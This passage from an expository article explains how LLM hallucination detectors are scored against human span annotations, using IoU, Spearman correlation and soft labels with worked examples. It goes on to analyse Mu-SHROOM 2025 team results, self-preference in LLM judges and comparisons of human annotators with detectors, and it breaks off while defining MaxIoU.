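# Comparing LLM hallucination judgements with human labels: span overlap, correlation and self-preference

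## What is compared, and how IoU and correlation are computed

A hallucination is content in a large language model (LLM) output that is false or unsupported by the reference used to check it, which may be a source text, an image or established fact. People cannot read everything that models write, so researchers build automated detectors that mark the hallucinated parts of an output. They test a detector by having people mark the same outputs and comparing the two sets of marks.

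The comparison involves a generator, human annotators and a detector. The generator is the model that wrote the output. The annotators read the output next to the reference and highlight errors, and the detector produces its own highlights automatically. Some detectors are small classifiers trained for the task. Others, usually called judges, are general-purpose LLMs prompted to find errors in the output. A model can judge its own output, and researchers suspect that it is then sometimes too lenient, a tendency known as self-preference.

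Two common scores for comparing a detector's marks with those of human annotators are simple to compute but easy to overinterpret. Intersection-over-union (IoU) measures how much the two sets of marks overlap. A rank correlation (Corr) measures whether the detector gives higher probabilities to characters that more annotators marked.

### Why annotators mark spans

Many benchmarks label each output as either hallucinated or not. In *When Models Lie, We Learn*, which introduced the 14-language dataset PsiloQA, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) object that anyone correcting the text needs to know which content is wrong, and this label does not identify it. The problem is worst in long answers that mix supported and unsupported statements. For example, a biography with one wrong date gets the same label as an entirely invented one.

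The alternative is to mark spans, continuous stretches of characters with a start and an end. In the first edition of SHROOM, a series of hallucination detection competitions, teams gave a yes or no for each output. In the second, the multilingual Mu-SHROOM of 2025, they had to mark where the hallucination was. Its organisers conceded in their FAQ that yes-or-no classification is simpler to implement and evaluate, but held that spans also show where hallucinations occur and how severe they are. The claim about severity is doubtful, because a span's length measures only the number of wrong characters. A wrong drug dose can be one digit long, while a harmless error in a street name can run to twenty letters.

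In Mu-SHROOM (Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025, *SemEval-2025 Task 3*), each annotator saw a question, a model's answer and the Wikipedia page from which the organisers had written the question. Their task was to highlight everything in the answer that the page did not support, marking the fewest characters that would need to be edited or deleted to make the answer correct. In the guidelines, the organisers encouraged annotators to be conservative and to prefer content words (nouns, main verbs, adjectives) to function words such as articles and prepositions. At least three people marked every answer.

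Even with these instructions, people draw the boundaries differently. If an answer wrongly says someone was born "in Lyon in 1921", one careful reader will mark "Lyon", another will mark "in Lyon", and a third may mark the whole phrase because the page gives no year. Vázquez and colleagues report "genuine disagreement" among their annotators about where a hallucination begins and ends. Scoring therefore requires a rule for combining several people's marks into one reference.

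### Soft labels and hard labels

The soft label of a character is the share of annotators who marked it as hallucinated. The hard label is a yes or no, obtained by applying a threshold to the soft label. In Mu-SHROOM, a character counts as hallucinated if its soft label is above 0.5. With four annotators, as in the German data, a two-two split therefore leaves the character unmarked.

A 20-character output is enough to show how these calculations work. Annotator A marks characters 5–8, annotator B marks 5–12 and annotator C marks 5–14. All three agree that an error starts at character 5 but disagree about where it ends.

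| Characters | Marked by | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | nobody | 0 | no |
| 5–8 | A, B, C | 1 | yes |
| 9–12 | B, C | 2/3 | yes |
| 13–14 | C | 1/3 | no |
| 15–20 | nobody | 0 | no |

The hard label is therefore 5–12, which happens to match B's span. The soft labels also reflect that A's span ended earlier and C's ended later.

With three annotators, a soft label can take only four values. *SKstars at SHROOM*, which describes an entry in the 2026 edition of the competition, reports 0.33, 0.67 and 1.00 for marked characters, and unmarked characters get 0. These values are rough estimates of the share of a larger group of readers who would mark the character. If half of all competent readers would mark a character, three independent annotators will be unanimous a quarter of the time, giving a soft label of 0 or 1 when the true share is 0.5. The estimates are less rough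 in parts of the Mu-SHROOM data, where some English answers had as many as 12 annotators.

Other datasets use other rules for the hard label. When Rykov and colleagues had three people check a sample of PsiloQA, they computed IoU against every character that at least one annotator had marked. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the edition of the competition for models that answer questions about images. It likewise counts every character with a soft label above zero. In the example, both rules extend the hard label from 5–12 to 5–14. With the same annotations, a detector that marks 5–12 is perfect under the majority rule but misses two characters under these rules. IoU figures from two datasets are therefore hard to compare unless both use the same threshold.

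### Intersection-over-union

Let G be the set of characters in the hard label and P the set of characters that the detector marked. Then

IoU = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|,

the number of characters marked on both sides divided by the number marked on either side. Statisticians know the same quantity as the Jaccard index. It is 0 when the two sets have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. The competitions compute it separately for each output and then average over outputs, with a special rule for outputs in which neither side marked anything.

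If a detector marks only characters 5–8 and the hard label is 5–12, the two spans share four characters and their union has eight, so the IoU is 4/8 = 0.50. A detector that marks 5–14 covers all eight labelled characters, and the union has ten, so its IoU is 8/10 = 0.80. A detector that marks the whole 20-character output gets 8/20 = 0.40.

Readers who know information retrieval will be more used to F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the detector's marks that are right) and recall (the share of the hard label that the detector found). For a single output each score fixes the other. Write TP for the characters marked by both sides, FP for those marked only by the detector and FN for those only in the hard label. IoU is TP/(TP + FP + FN) and F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), from which it follows that

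F1 = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU).

The IoUs of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.40 correspond to F1 values of 0.67, 0.89 and 0.57. F1 is never lower than IoU, so the same marks will look better in a paper that reports F1 than in one that reports IoU. The two scores always rank detectors in the same order on a single output, but their averages over several outputs can rank them differently. For example, a detector with IoUs of 0.5 and 0.5 on two outputs has a mean IoU of 0.50 and a mean F1 of 0.67, while another with IoUs of 1.0 and 0.1 has a higher mean IoU (0.55) but a lower mean F1 (0.59).

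Omissions lower IoU more than additions of the same size. Leaving out four of the eight characters lowers IoU to 0.50, while adding four wrong ones to a complete answer lowers it only to 8/12, or 0.67. Marking one more character raises the expected IoU if the probability that it belongs to the hard label exceeds about IoU/(1 + IoU), which is one third when the current IoU is 0.5. Teams competing on IoU therefore have a reason to mark generously, although the Mu-SHROOM annotators had instructions to mark as little as possible.

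IoU also doesn't show the direction of an error. Marking characters 5–8 is too lenient, and marking 5–20 is far too strict because it adds eight unnecessary characters to the eight correct ones, yet both give 0.50. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know whether a judge is lenient towards certain outputs, so IoU has to be read together with a count of what the judge missed and what it added.

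### Spearman correlation with tied ranks

A hard label assumes one correct answer. Vázquez and colleagues thought this too simple for the Mu-SHROOM data, given how much the annotators disagreed, so they added a second score computed from the soft labels. For each output, they computed the Spearman correlation between the soft label of each character and the probability that the detector gave to that character.

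Spearman correlation compares two rankings of the same characters, one by soft label and one by the detector's probability. Both rankings run from lowest to highest, and characters with equal values share the average of the positions they occupy. The score is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of ranks. It is +1 when the orders agree completely, including ties, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

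In the example ten characters have a soft label of 0. They occupy positions 1 to 10 and each gets rank 5.5. The two characters at 1/3 share rank 11.5, the four at 2/3 share 14.5 and the four at 1 share 18.5. A detector that marks only 5–8, with probability 1 there and 0 elsewhere, has sixteen characters at rank 8.5 and four at rank 18.5. The mean rank is 10.5 on both sides. Multiplying the deviations from it character by character and adding up gives 320, the squared deviations sum to 572 for the people and 320 for the detector, and so

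Corr = 320 / √(572 × 320) ≈ 0.75.

Many textbooks give a shortcut based on squared rank differences, 1 − 6Σd²/(n³ − n), which holds only when there are no ties. It would give 0.81 here, but it is unusable for this kind of data because nearly every character is tied with others.

The same calculation for other sets of marks, each with a single even probability, gives the following results.

| Detector marks | IoU | F1 | Corr |
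|---|---|---|---|
| 5–8 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 5–12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 5–14 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 5–20 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 1–20 | 0.40 | 0.57 | undefined |

The detector that reproduces the hard label exactly ranks first on IoU but second on Corr. The one that marks 5–14 has a slightly higher Corr because it separates every character that at least one annotator marked from every character that none marked. Neither reaches a Corr of 1.00, because a yes-or-no detector has only two levels and the annotators' labels have four. The highest Corr that any such detector can reach on this output is 0.93, and scoring higher requires graded probabilities. A low Corr can therefore mean that a detector didn't grade its probabilities, even if it found the right places.

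The bottom row has no correlation because the detector gives every character the same probability, so its characters can't be ranked. The scoring programs use a rule to assign a value in such cases, and in Mu-SHROOM this detector gets 0 for the output.

The correlation is computed separately for each output, so it also does not measure differences between outputs. A detector could give its most suspect characters 0.9 in a nearly faultless answer and 0.2 in a thoroughly invented one, and its average Corr would still be perfect if it ranked the characters within each answer correctly. A high Corr therefore does not show that a detector can sort answers by how much they need checking.

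### IoU has no correction for chance

The detector that marks all 20 characters does not distinguish hallucinated text from the rest, yet its IoU is 0.40, the share of the output that lies inside the hard label. A detector that marks each character by coin toss would average about 0.29. Some measures of agreement subtract the agreement expected from guessing, so an uninformative detector scores near zero. IoU has no such correction, and an uninformative detector's score depends on how much of the text is hallucinated.

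*keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vemula and Krishnamurthy, 2025) lists the Mu-SHROOM results of a baseline that marks every character of every answer. The baseline's IoU varies widely by language: 0.19 in Spanish, 0.35 in English and 0.54 in Swedish. An IoU of 0.45 would be more than twice the baseline in Spanish but well below it in Swedish. Averaging IoU over languages, or comparing scores from different datasets, therefore mixes the detector's skill with the density of errors in the text.

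Vemula and Krishnamurthy's own system samples 20 further answers to the same question from a small LLM and treats as suspect the parts of the original answer on which the samples diverge. Its IoU was 0.40 in Swedish, 0.46 in Finnish and 0.47 in Chinese, in each case lower than that of the baseline that marks everything (0.54, 0.49 and 0.48). But its correlations were 0.22, 0.33 and 0.16, against practically zero for the baseline, so it had picked up something about where the errors were, which IoU alone would not have shown. Corr is the safer guide to whether a detector has any information at all, because an order unrelated to the annotators' averages out at 0.

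### A high correlation does not show calibration

Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the probabilities, not their size. Suppose one detector gives 0.9 to characters 5–8, 0.6 to 9–12, 0.3 to 13–14 and 0 to the rest. A second gives 0.09, 0.06 and 0.03 to the same three ranges and 0 to the rest. Both rank the characters exactly as the soft labels do, so both get a Corr of 1.00. But the first detector's probabilities are close to the shares of annotators who marked each range (1, 2/3 and 1/3), while the second gives a 9 per cent chance of hallucination to characters that every annotator marked.

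A detector is well calibrated if its probabilities can be taken at face value, and descriptions of Corr often borrow this term. Vázquez and colleagues wrote that the correlation in Mu-SHROOM in effect measures the "human calibration" of the systems, and the SHROOM-Visions overview by Vázquez and colleagues describes it as rewarding "well-calibrated confidence profiles". Participating teams use the term too. In *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions*, Kulakov, Solikhov and Bondarenko (2026) call the score "confidence calibration" and present their gain on it as an improvement in calibration. That gain, from 0.19 for the official baseline to 0.47 on average over four languages, shows better ordering, not necessarily better calibration.

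The term "human calibration" comes from *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022). Calibration usually compares a model's confidence with how often it is right, and treats the annotators' majority vote as the right answer. Baan and colleagues showed that this goes wrong when people really disagree. A hypothetical classifier that perfectly reproduced the share of annotators choosing each answer would always choose the majority answer, so its accuracy would be 100 per cent, but its confidence would be lower than that wherever annotators were divided. It would therefore count as badly calibrated under the standard measure. Baan and colleagues proposed comparing the model's probabilities with the annotators' shares for each item, and offered separate measures for different aspects of the comparison. One checks only whether the model ranks the possible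 answers in the same order as people do and, as they note, is not sensitive to the magnitude of the probabilities. Another, which they call the strictest and most informative, is the distance between the two sets of probabilities.

They tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentence pairs that were each labelled by 100 people. Then they applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme without changing their order. The usual calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.03 and the average distance to the human shares fell from 0.26 to 0.22, but the ranking score stayed at 0.62. The Spearman score of the SHROOM tasks uses a different formula, but it is also unaffected by any change that preserves order.

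For a yes-or-no question like whether a character is hallucinated, Baan and colleagues' distance is the absolute difference between the detector's probability and the soft label. Averaged over the 20 characters of the example, the distance is 0.04 for the detector with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, 0.33 for the detector with a tenth of those values, and 0.13 for the detector that marks characters 5–14 with probability 1. The third detector is therefore clearly better than the second on distance but worse on Corr, 0.93 against 1.00.

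IoU catches some of what Corr misses. When a Mu-SHROOM team submitted only probabilities, the organisers converted them to marks using a cutoff of 0.5. The timid detector, whose probabilities never exceed 0.09, would have no marks left and would score an IoU of 0 despite its perfect correlation. A similar problem may explain the HausaNLP team's English result, a Corr of 0.42 and an IoU of 0.03, though other faults could produce the same pattern. But the cutoff tests only which side of 0.5 each probability falls on. A detector that gave 0.52, 0.51 and 0.01 to the three zones would have a perfect IoU and Corr, even though its probabilities would be far from the annotators' judgements. A claim about calibration needs a measure of that distance, which neither score provides.

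### Self-preference and the need for human labels

A judge shows self-preference when it treats its own outputs more leniently than their quality, as rated by people, warrants. In span marking, a judge with self-preference would leave human-marked errors unmarked more often in its own text than in comparable text from other generators.

The judge's marks alone cannot establish whether it favours its own answers. Suppose a judge marks 5 per cent of the characters in its own answers and 10 per cent in those of another model. The judge is right that its answers are better if people also find 5 and 10 per cent, but it has marked too little of its own text if people find 10 per cent in both. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a simulation in which the bias stays fixed and only the quality of the judge's own answers changes. When those answers were worse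 than the other answers, the bias made up part of the difference and the judge's scores looked even-handed. When they were better, the gap in scores was much larger than the bias. The judge's scores alone revealed the bias only when the answers were of equal quality.

Measuring self-preference requires human labels on outputs from several generators, including the judge, because some judges are lenient with every generator. A judge that misses half of its own errors shows no self-preference if it also misses half of the errors in other generators' outputs.

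Some researchers try to measure self-preference without human labels. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) uses other automated judges to find answers of equal quality, then tests whether a judge still favours its own. Scoring cost about $78, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotation. The result depends on the accuracy of the automated quality ratings, and if LLMs tend to overlook the same errors, those ratings will miss them too. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares a judge's preference for its own wrong answers with its preference for similarly wrong answers from a model of about the same ability. This guards against mistaking confusion on hard questions for favouritism, but it still requires knowing which answers are wrong.

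## The Mu-SHROOM task of 2025: scoring detectors in 14 languages

Mu-SHROOM took much of its scoring from the first SHROOM competition, which ran in 2024 and asked for one verdict per output. *SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 4,000 English outputs: 1,500 machine translations, 1,500 definitions of a word as used in a sentence, and 1,000 paraphrases. Five paid annotators compared each output with a reference text and judged whether the reference supported all the information in the output, and the majority answer became the label.

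The five annotators split three to two on 29 to 32 per cent of the outputs, depending on the part of the dataset. Such splits would be rare if people shared a clear idea of what counts as a hallucination. In one case, the answer depended on whether the word "cigarette" covers anything rolled up and smoked or only tobacco. Mickus and colleagues concluded that hallucination is a matter of degree, but acknowledged that a larger panel might have shown more consensus. They also reviewed 200 answers from ten annotators, including the five fastest in the pool, and could reconstruct a reason for every answer. This check is lenient, because people can find reasons for either answer in a borderline case, but it makes random clicking an unlikely explanation for the splits.

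The best teams reached an accuracy of 0.85 without access to the generator and 0.81 on a separate set with access. A detector that got every clear case right and guessed at random on the split cases, about 30 per cent of the data, would score 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85. Mickus and colleagues point out that the top scores are consistent with this pattern. Checking whether the errors fell on the split cases would take a separate accuracy figure for each level of agreement, not just the totals.

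The 2024 task also used a Spearman correlation, as a tie-breaker, but computed it across outputs. A detector did well if it gave higher probabilities to outputs that more annotators had rejected. Mu-SHROOM computed Corr within each output, so the metric no longer measured whether a detector could tell which outputs were worse than others.

### Questions, answers and annotators

Mickus and colleagues ended by asking whether their findings would hold for modern LLMs and for languages other than English, and whether detectors could locate errors within a text. Vázquez and colleagues addressed all three questions in Mu-SHROOM. General-purpose LLMs with publicly available weights generated the texts by answering factual questions in 14 languages.

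Hailemariam, Maldonado Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *LCTeam at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, report that participants received each question and answer, the name of the model that generated the answer, and the model's output tokens with their logits (the raw scores from which a model chooses its next token). About 500 answers in ten languages came with human labels for development. The test set had 1,902 answers, with 99 to 154 per language. Basque, Catalan, Czech and Farsi appeared only in the test set, so teams had no labelled examples in those languages.

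One English question was what the Dutch swimmer Petra van Staveren won a gold medal for. The generator misspelt her name and answered that she "won a silver medal in the 2008 Summer Olympics in Beijing, China". The annotators' Wikipedia page was not among the materials that Hailemariam and colleagues list for participants, so a detector had to rely on built-in knowledge or find its own source. A statement can be true but missing from the page, and a judge that correctly classifies it as true would lose points for leaving it unmarked.

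Liu and Chen (2025), in *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, raise a related objection to the guidelines, which define a hallucination as content that the reference doesn't support and then restate this as an answer that is "more specific than it should be". Liu and Chen argue that these are different faults. Adding "Beijing, China" after naming the 2008 Olympics is unnecessary but not false, and annotators will differ on how much detail is too much. The objection seems right to me only where the reference supports the extra detail. If the page doesn't mention it, annotators would mark it under either half of the definition.

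Annotators disagreed over the boundaries of the error in the answer "The Swedish navy was founded in 1625", whose labels Hailemariam and colleagues reproduce. All the annotators marked the year, 2 in 11 also marked "was founded in", and 1 in 11 marked "The Swedish navy". The simplest reading is that nine of eleven people marked only the year, one marked "was founded in 1625" and one marked the whole statement. With the 0.5 threshold, the hard label is the year alone. The whole-statement marking has an IoU of 4/36, or 0.11, against that label, although all eleven people found the same mistake. Under the any-mark rule that the organisers adopted in 2026, the hard label would be the whole statement.

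The IoU for this answer, averaged over all pairs of annotators, is about 0.72, and this is an easy case with one short error. Agreement also seems to vary by language. In *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi (2025) attribute their first places in Arabic and Basque to more consistent annotation, and their weaker English result to the larger number of English annotators. This explanation is doubtful, because a majority of twelve people is usually more stable than a majority of three, and the best IoU of any team was lower in Basque (0.61) than in English (0.65). How well one annotator matches the others is a more direct guide to a language's difficulty. *Mycelium* (2026), a later study of hallucination benchmarks, examines this by leaving out one annotator at a time.

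### The ranking rule and the results

Vázquez and colleagues kept the 2024 format of ranking teams by one score and breaking ties with another. IoU replaced accuracy as the main score, and Corr broke ties. The ranking therefore depended mainly on the marked spans, which a reader would use to check an answer. Two teams rarely have exactly the same average IoU over 150 answers, so Corr had almost no influence on the order.

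The competition drew 43 teams and 2,618 submissions. The organisers added three baselines to each ranking: a neural classifier, a system that marks every character and a system that marks none. Hailemariam and colleagues list the best official IoU in each language.

| Language | Test answers | Best IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 150 | 0.79 |
| Hindi | 150 | 0.75 |
| Catalan | 100 | 0.72 |
| Farsi | 100 | 0.71 |
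| Arabic | 150 | 0.67 |
| English | 154 | 0.65 |
| Finnish | 150 | 0.65 |
| French | 150 | 0.65 |
| Swedish | 147 | 0.64 |
| German | 150 | 0.62 |
| Basque | 99 | 0.61 |
| Chinese | 150 | 0.55 |
| Czech | 100 | 0.54 |
| Spanish | 152 | 0.53 |

Spanish comes last, but its winner beat the mark-everything baseline by 0.34, compared with 0.30 in English, 0.16 in Finnish, 0.10 in Swedish and 0.07 in Chinese.

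The Chinese ranking is the hardest to interpret. Liu and Chen note that the baseline that marks everything would have placed seventh among 26 teams. In the data, they found answers that had broken down into near-nonsense, such as a list of a director's films interrupted by percentages of "white people". Annotators had marked some of the stray brackets and percentage signs but not others. No detector can predict such choices, so the safest policy for a text like this is to mark nearly all of it.

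IoU counts characters and ignores how they are grouped into spans, so a detector can score well with marks that a reader would find very hard to use. The human labels had about 11 spans per Chinese answer, averaging 34 characters. The classifier from Hailemariam and colleagues, who came second in Chinese, produced about 138 fragments averaging 1.6 characters.

A team from Airbus won in Spanish. *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Kobus, Lancelot and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's attempts with few-shot prompting (giving an LLM a few worked examples), token classifiers and an LLM fine-tuned on synthetic data. Their entry had the best IoU, but Vázquez and colleagues list its Corr as close to zero, which did not affect its place under the ranking rule. With marks that good, simply giving probability 1 to the marked characters and 0 to the rest should have produced a clearly positive correlation.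 The submitted probabilities were therefore probably unrelated to the marks, or the same for every character.

### LLMs in place of a crowd

A single LLM run gives only one set of marks, so several teams tried to imitate the group of annotators behind the soft labels. Hikal and colleagues, competing as MSA, used four LLMs: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen2.5-Max, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. One model read the question and answer and extracted the suspect spans. The other three each estimated the probability that each span was hallucinated, and the average became the span's soft label. Spans with an average of at least 0.7 became hard marks. On the development data, a cutoff of 0.5 had produced too many false alarms and 0.8 had missed subtle errors.

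The team then rotated the roles so that each model served once as the extractor. The choice of extractor made a large difference in some languages. In Italian, IoU was 0.48 with Qwen as the extractor and 0.74 with GPT-4o, although the same four models took part both times. In Basque, all four arrangements scored between 0.60 and 0.61. The extractor could matter this much because the voters could only accept or reject what it proposed, and could not add an error it had missed, such as a wrong date.

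This loosely imitates the human procedure. Each annotator drew spans independently, so disagreement about boundaries shows up in the soft label. In MSA's system, the voters judged spans whose boundaries were already fixed, and every character in a span got the same probability. That probability was an average of the voters' stated confidence, which need not match the share of people who would mark the text. Even so, the system came first in two languages and second in three more. In English, the arrangement with Qwen as extractor had the lowest IoU (0.51) but the highest Corr (0.54), so the best choice of extractor depended on the score.

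Liu and Chen, competing as CCNU, came closer to what the annotators did. They ran one LLM 12 times on each answer and set each token's soft label to the share of runs that marked it. To make the judgements more varied, they gave the runs different expert roles, which an earlier LLM call had proposed to suit the question. In each run, the model answered the question itself, then compared the generator's answer with its own and with a summary of a Wikipedia article found by keyword search.

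Because LLMs are bad at counting character positions, the model returned a copy of the answer with the errors in double angle brackets. In a test with the small model Llama-3.1-8B, this raised English IoU from 0.34 to 0.40. The models kept marking typing errors, which annotators usually left alone, but when Liu and Chen told them to ignore these, IoU fell from 0.40 to 0.29. The two researchers suspect that the model couldn't tell typing errors from hallucinations and stopped marking some hallucinations as well.

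CCNU came first in Hindi with an IoU of 0.75. Overall, it ranked better on Corr than on IoU, with mean reciprocal ranks of 0.34 and 0.26. This measure is 1 for a team that always comes first and falls towards 0 for lower places. Liu and Chen think the simulated crowd probably explains the difference. This is plausible because 12 runs allow 13 levels of probability, compared with two for a single run. But they report no comparison with a single run or with 12 runs in the same role, so the contribution of the roles is unknown.

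Twelve runs of one model are also much less independent than twelve people. If the model has learned the wrong date for a king taking the throne, it may repeat the mistake in every role, and the share of runs that mark the span will then be 0 or 1, with no sign of doubt. Variation between runs reflects how unstable the model's marking is, while variation between annotators also reflects different habits in drawing boundaries and different readings of the guidelines.

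Ranking by IoU influenced which LLM Liu and Chen chose for their English submission. On the English development data, GPT-4o had a Corr of 0.63 and an IoU of 0.52, while DeepSeek-V3 had 0.56 and 0.55. They submitted DeepSeek's results. Cost also mattered, since running one language cost about $10 with GPT-4o and $0.15 with DeepSeek, but they would have had a reason to pay for GPT-4o if the competition had ranked entries by Corr.

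### HausaNLP's English result

The HausaNLP team's English entry had the widest gap between the scores in the opposite direction, with an IoU of 0.032 and a Corr of 0.422. It placed 42nd on IoU and 24th on Corr. Bala, Abubakar and colleagues (2025), in *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, fine-tuned ModernBERT, a compact text classifier, on 400 synthetic examples made with ChatGPT. They submitted the classifier's output as both yes-or-no marks and confidence scores.

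Bala and colleagues attribute the low IoU to the difficulty of finding exact boundaries. Boundary errors are unlikely to explain a score this low, since marking only half of the correct span, or a span twice as long that contains it, still gives an IoU of 0.50.

The exact figure suggests a different cause, that HausaNLP's entry marked no spans. In the overview by Vázquez and colleagues, its IoU is 0.0325, the same as that of the baseline that marks nothing. The scoring rule gives full credit when neither the system nor the hard label marks anything, so a system with no marks scores 1 on answers with an empty hard label and 0 on the rest. Evidently five of the 154 English test answers had an empty hard label, since 5/154 is 0.0325. HausaNLP's probabilities still ranked the characters moderately well.

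Bala and colleagues don't give the cutoff that turned probabilities into marks, so the reason for the missing marks is unclear. The classifier's probabilities for hallucination may have rarely or never reached the cutoff, which can happen when most tokens in the training data are correct. Or the team may have lost the marks when converting them to the submission format. The development results, a precision of 0.49, a recall of 0.54 and an F1 of 0.43, don't settle which explanation is right. F1 calculated from a single precision and recall always lies between them, so these figures must be averages of some kind. If they are averages over the two classes, hallucinated and not, the recall is barely better than the 0.50 that a classifier gets by always giving the same answer, which would favour the first explanation.

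Hailemariam and colleagues also fine-tuned a text classifier, XLM-RoBERTa, and applied a cutoff of 0.5. Its Corr in Spanish and Czech (0.43 and 0.44) was about the same as HausaNLP's, and its IoU was 0.44 and 0.41. The languages differ, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that a detector with a similar Corr can have more than ten times HausaNLP's IoU. If the cutoff was the problem, the 50 labelled English answers in the development set would have been enough to find a workable one.

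The 2024 results contain a milder version of the same pattern. The Skoltech team had a correlation of 0.67, about the same as teams with an accuracy of 0.80, but its accuracy was only 0.68, below the baseline. Another team, CAISA, had an accuracy of 0.68 and a correlation of −0.43, which suggests it submitted its probabilities the wrong way round. A large gap between the two scores is a reason to check the submission before drawing conclusions about the detector.

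### What a high rank meant

Systems that ranked near the top on IoU could find much of the text that a majority of annotators marked, at least where they clearly beat the mark-everything baseline. LLM judges could do this without training on span labels, even in languages with no labelled examples, as MSA's did when it placed first in Basque.

The ranking is much weaker evidence that a detector avoids flagging correct answers. Only five of the 154 English answers had an empty hard label. A detector that raised a false alarm on all five would lose 0.03 of its average IoU, less than the difference between many neighbouring systems. In ordinary use, where most answers may be correct, flagging correct answers this often could make the detector useless.

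Small differences in rank also mean little. If the IoU of individual answers has a standard deviation of 0.35, which is plausible for a score that is often close to 0 or 1, an average over 100 answers has a standard error of 0.035. In Basque, that is about the difference between MSA in first place (0.61) and CCNU in third (0.58), although comparing systems on the same answers is somewhat more precise than this suggests. Teams also made about 61 submissions each on average over all languages, and the reported ranks of MSA and Hailemariam and colleagues are those of their best entries. In 2024, teams that submitted more tended to rank higher, and Mickus and colleagues noted that luck alone could produce this, because the best of many entries tends to score higher than the best of a few.

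Ranks are also weak evidence of which methods work. After the competition, Hailemariam and colleagues retrained their classifier without the examples they had machine-translated from other languages, and they also switched to a larger version of the model. Its Finnish IoU rose from 0.42, which had placed 21st of 27, to 0.61, within 0.04 of the winner. Its Spanish IoU fell from 0.44 to 0.38. They conclude that the translated examples gave no clear advantage, but the comparison can't separate the effect of removing those examples from the effect of using a larger model.

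The official scores contain no evidence on self-preference. They average over all the generators in a language, and several of the leading judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini, could not have been generators because their weights are not public. Researchers could test for self-preference with the same data by using one of the open generators as a judge, since every answer is labelled with the model that generated it.

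## Scoring people as if they were detectors

The best English entry in Mu-SHROOM had an IoU of 0.65 out of a possible 1. To judge that score, researchers can treat one person's marks as a detector's output and score them in the same way. If careful people average 0.95 on the same answers, even the winner marked a lot of text wrongly, but if they average 0.55, the winner was closer to the consensus than most of the people who created it.

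### The UCSC team against its own system

A team from the University of California, Santa Cruz (UCSC) had the best average rank over the 14 languages of Mu-SHROOM. Their system, described in *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025), searches the web for text relevant to the question, prompts an LLM to pick out the parts of the answer that this text doesn't support, and then locates those parts in the answer. The team also marked the English validation answers by hand and scored themselves against the official labels.

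| | IoU | Corr |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring team member | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Average team member | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Highest-scoring team member | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Best system | 0.57 | 0.55 |

In their introduction, Huang and colleagues write that simple prompting with good context can detect hallucinations with "better-than-human accuracy". They add that even their best annotator did significantly worse than all of their LLM-based systems, but their results contradict this. Of the seven English versions they compare, four had a validation IoU below 0.48, including two that scored 0.22 and 0.23. With about 50 answers, an average IoU can easily be off by 0.05, so the gap between the best annotator and the best system is uncertain.

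Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for their low scores. They didn't have the exact reference texts that the official annotators used, so they may have judged the same statement differently. They may also have followed different guidelines about what to mark. Either would lower a person's score without making that person worse at spotting false statements.

In the team's experiments, GPT-4o-mini had a validation IoU of 0.41 without any retrieved text, slightly below the average team member. With text retrieved for the question, it had 0.55. This 0.14 gain is as large as the gap between the average team member and the best system. The team members may have looked things up too, so the two differences aren't strictly comparable, but not having the right text could plausibly explain much of why they scored lower.

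The system also had help with the marking conventions. Huang and colleagues used an automatic search to find the instructions and worked examples that scored best against the official labels. They tuned each prompt on one half of the validation answers and scored it on the other, so it couldn't score well by memorising answers. But both halves followed the same conventions, which the tuning was meant to teach the system. Tuning raised GPT-4o's English IoU on the test set from 0.55 to 0.61. A fair comparison would give people similar practice with the official labels.

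Even with the same context and guidelines, a person is at a disadvantage against a system tuned to the consensus. In the 20-character example, annotators A (5–8), B (5–12) and C (5–14) have IoUs of 0.50, 1.00 and 0.80 against the hard label of 5–12, an average of 0.77. A detector that has learned where most people stop marking gets 1.00. It would count as better than human on this output, although it found only the error that all three people also found.

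Corr puts people at a further disadvantage because their marks are yes or no, while the UCSC team prompted the model for a probability with each span. When the team combined the marks of five systems, English Corr on the test set rose to 0.65, while the individual systems scored between 0.49 and 0.54 or 0.55. Pooling the marks of five people would probably raise their Corr too, so a combined system should be compared with a panel of people.

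A low IoU can have little to do with a lack of knowledge. The two versions with the lowest IoU broke the answer into separate facts and checked each against a graph of entities and relations built from the retrieved text. On manual inspection, Huang and colleagues found that this step identified false facts reasonably well. The next step, which mapped those facts back to characters in the answer, was extremely unreliable and ruined the score. A well-informed person who marks text in an unusual way could have the same problem in a milder form.

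The UCSC result therefore supports only the narrower claim that the best system predicted the official marks better than the team members did. To show that a system finds errors better than people do, someone has to examine the disputed passages and decide who was right. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) had human adjudicators review disagreements between LLMs and the original annotators, and they sided with the LLMs in most cases. This is more direct evidence than an overlap score. But the adjudicators favoured the LLMs especially where the LLMs had given detailed reasons and pointed to specific spans. In one of the datasets, the annotators had given only a yes or no for each summary, so the adjudicators had no human explanation to compare with the LLM's, and some may have accepted a persuasive but mistaken one. The adjudicators also often disagreed with each other.

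### MaxIoU

Because their own marks agreed so poorly, Huang and colleagues introduced a score called MaxIoU, which compares a detector with each annotator separately and keeps the best match. If P is the set of characters that the detector marked and Hᵢ the set that annotator i marked, then

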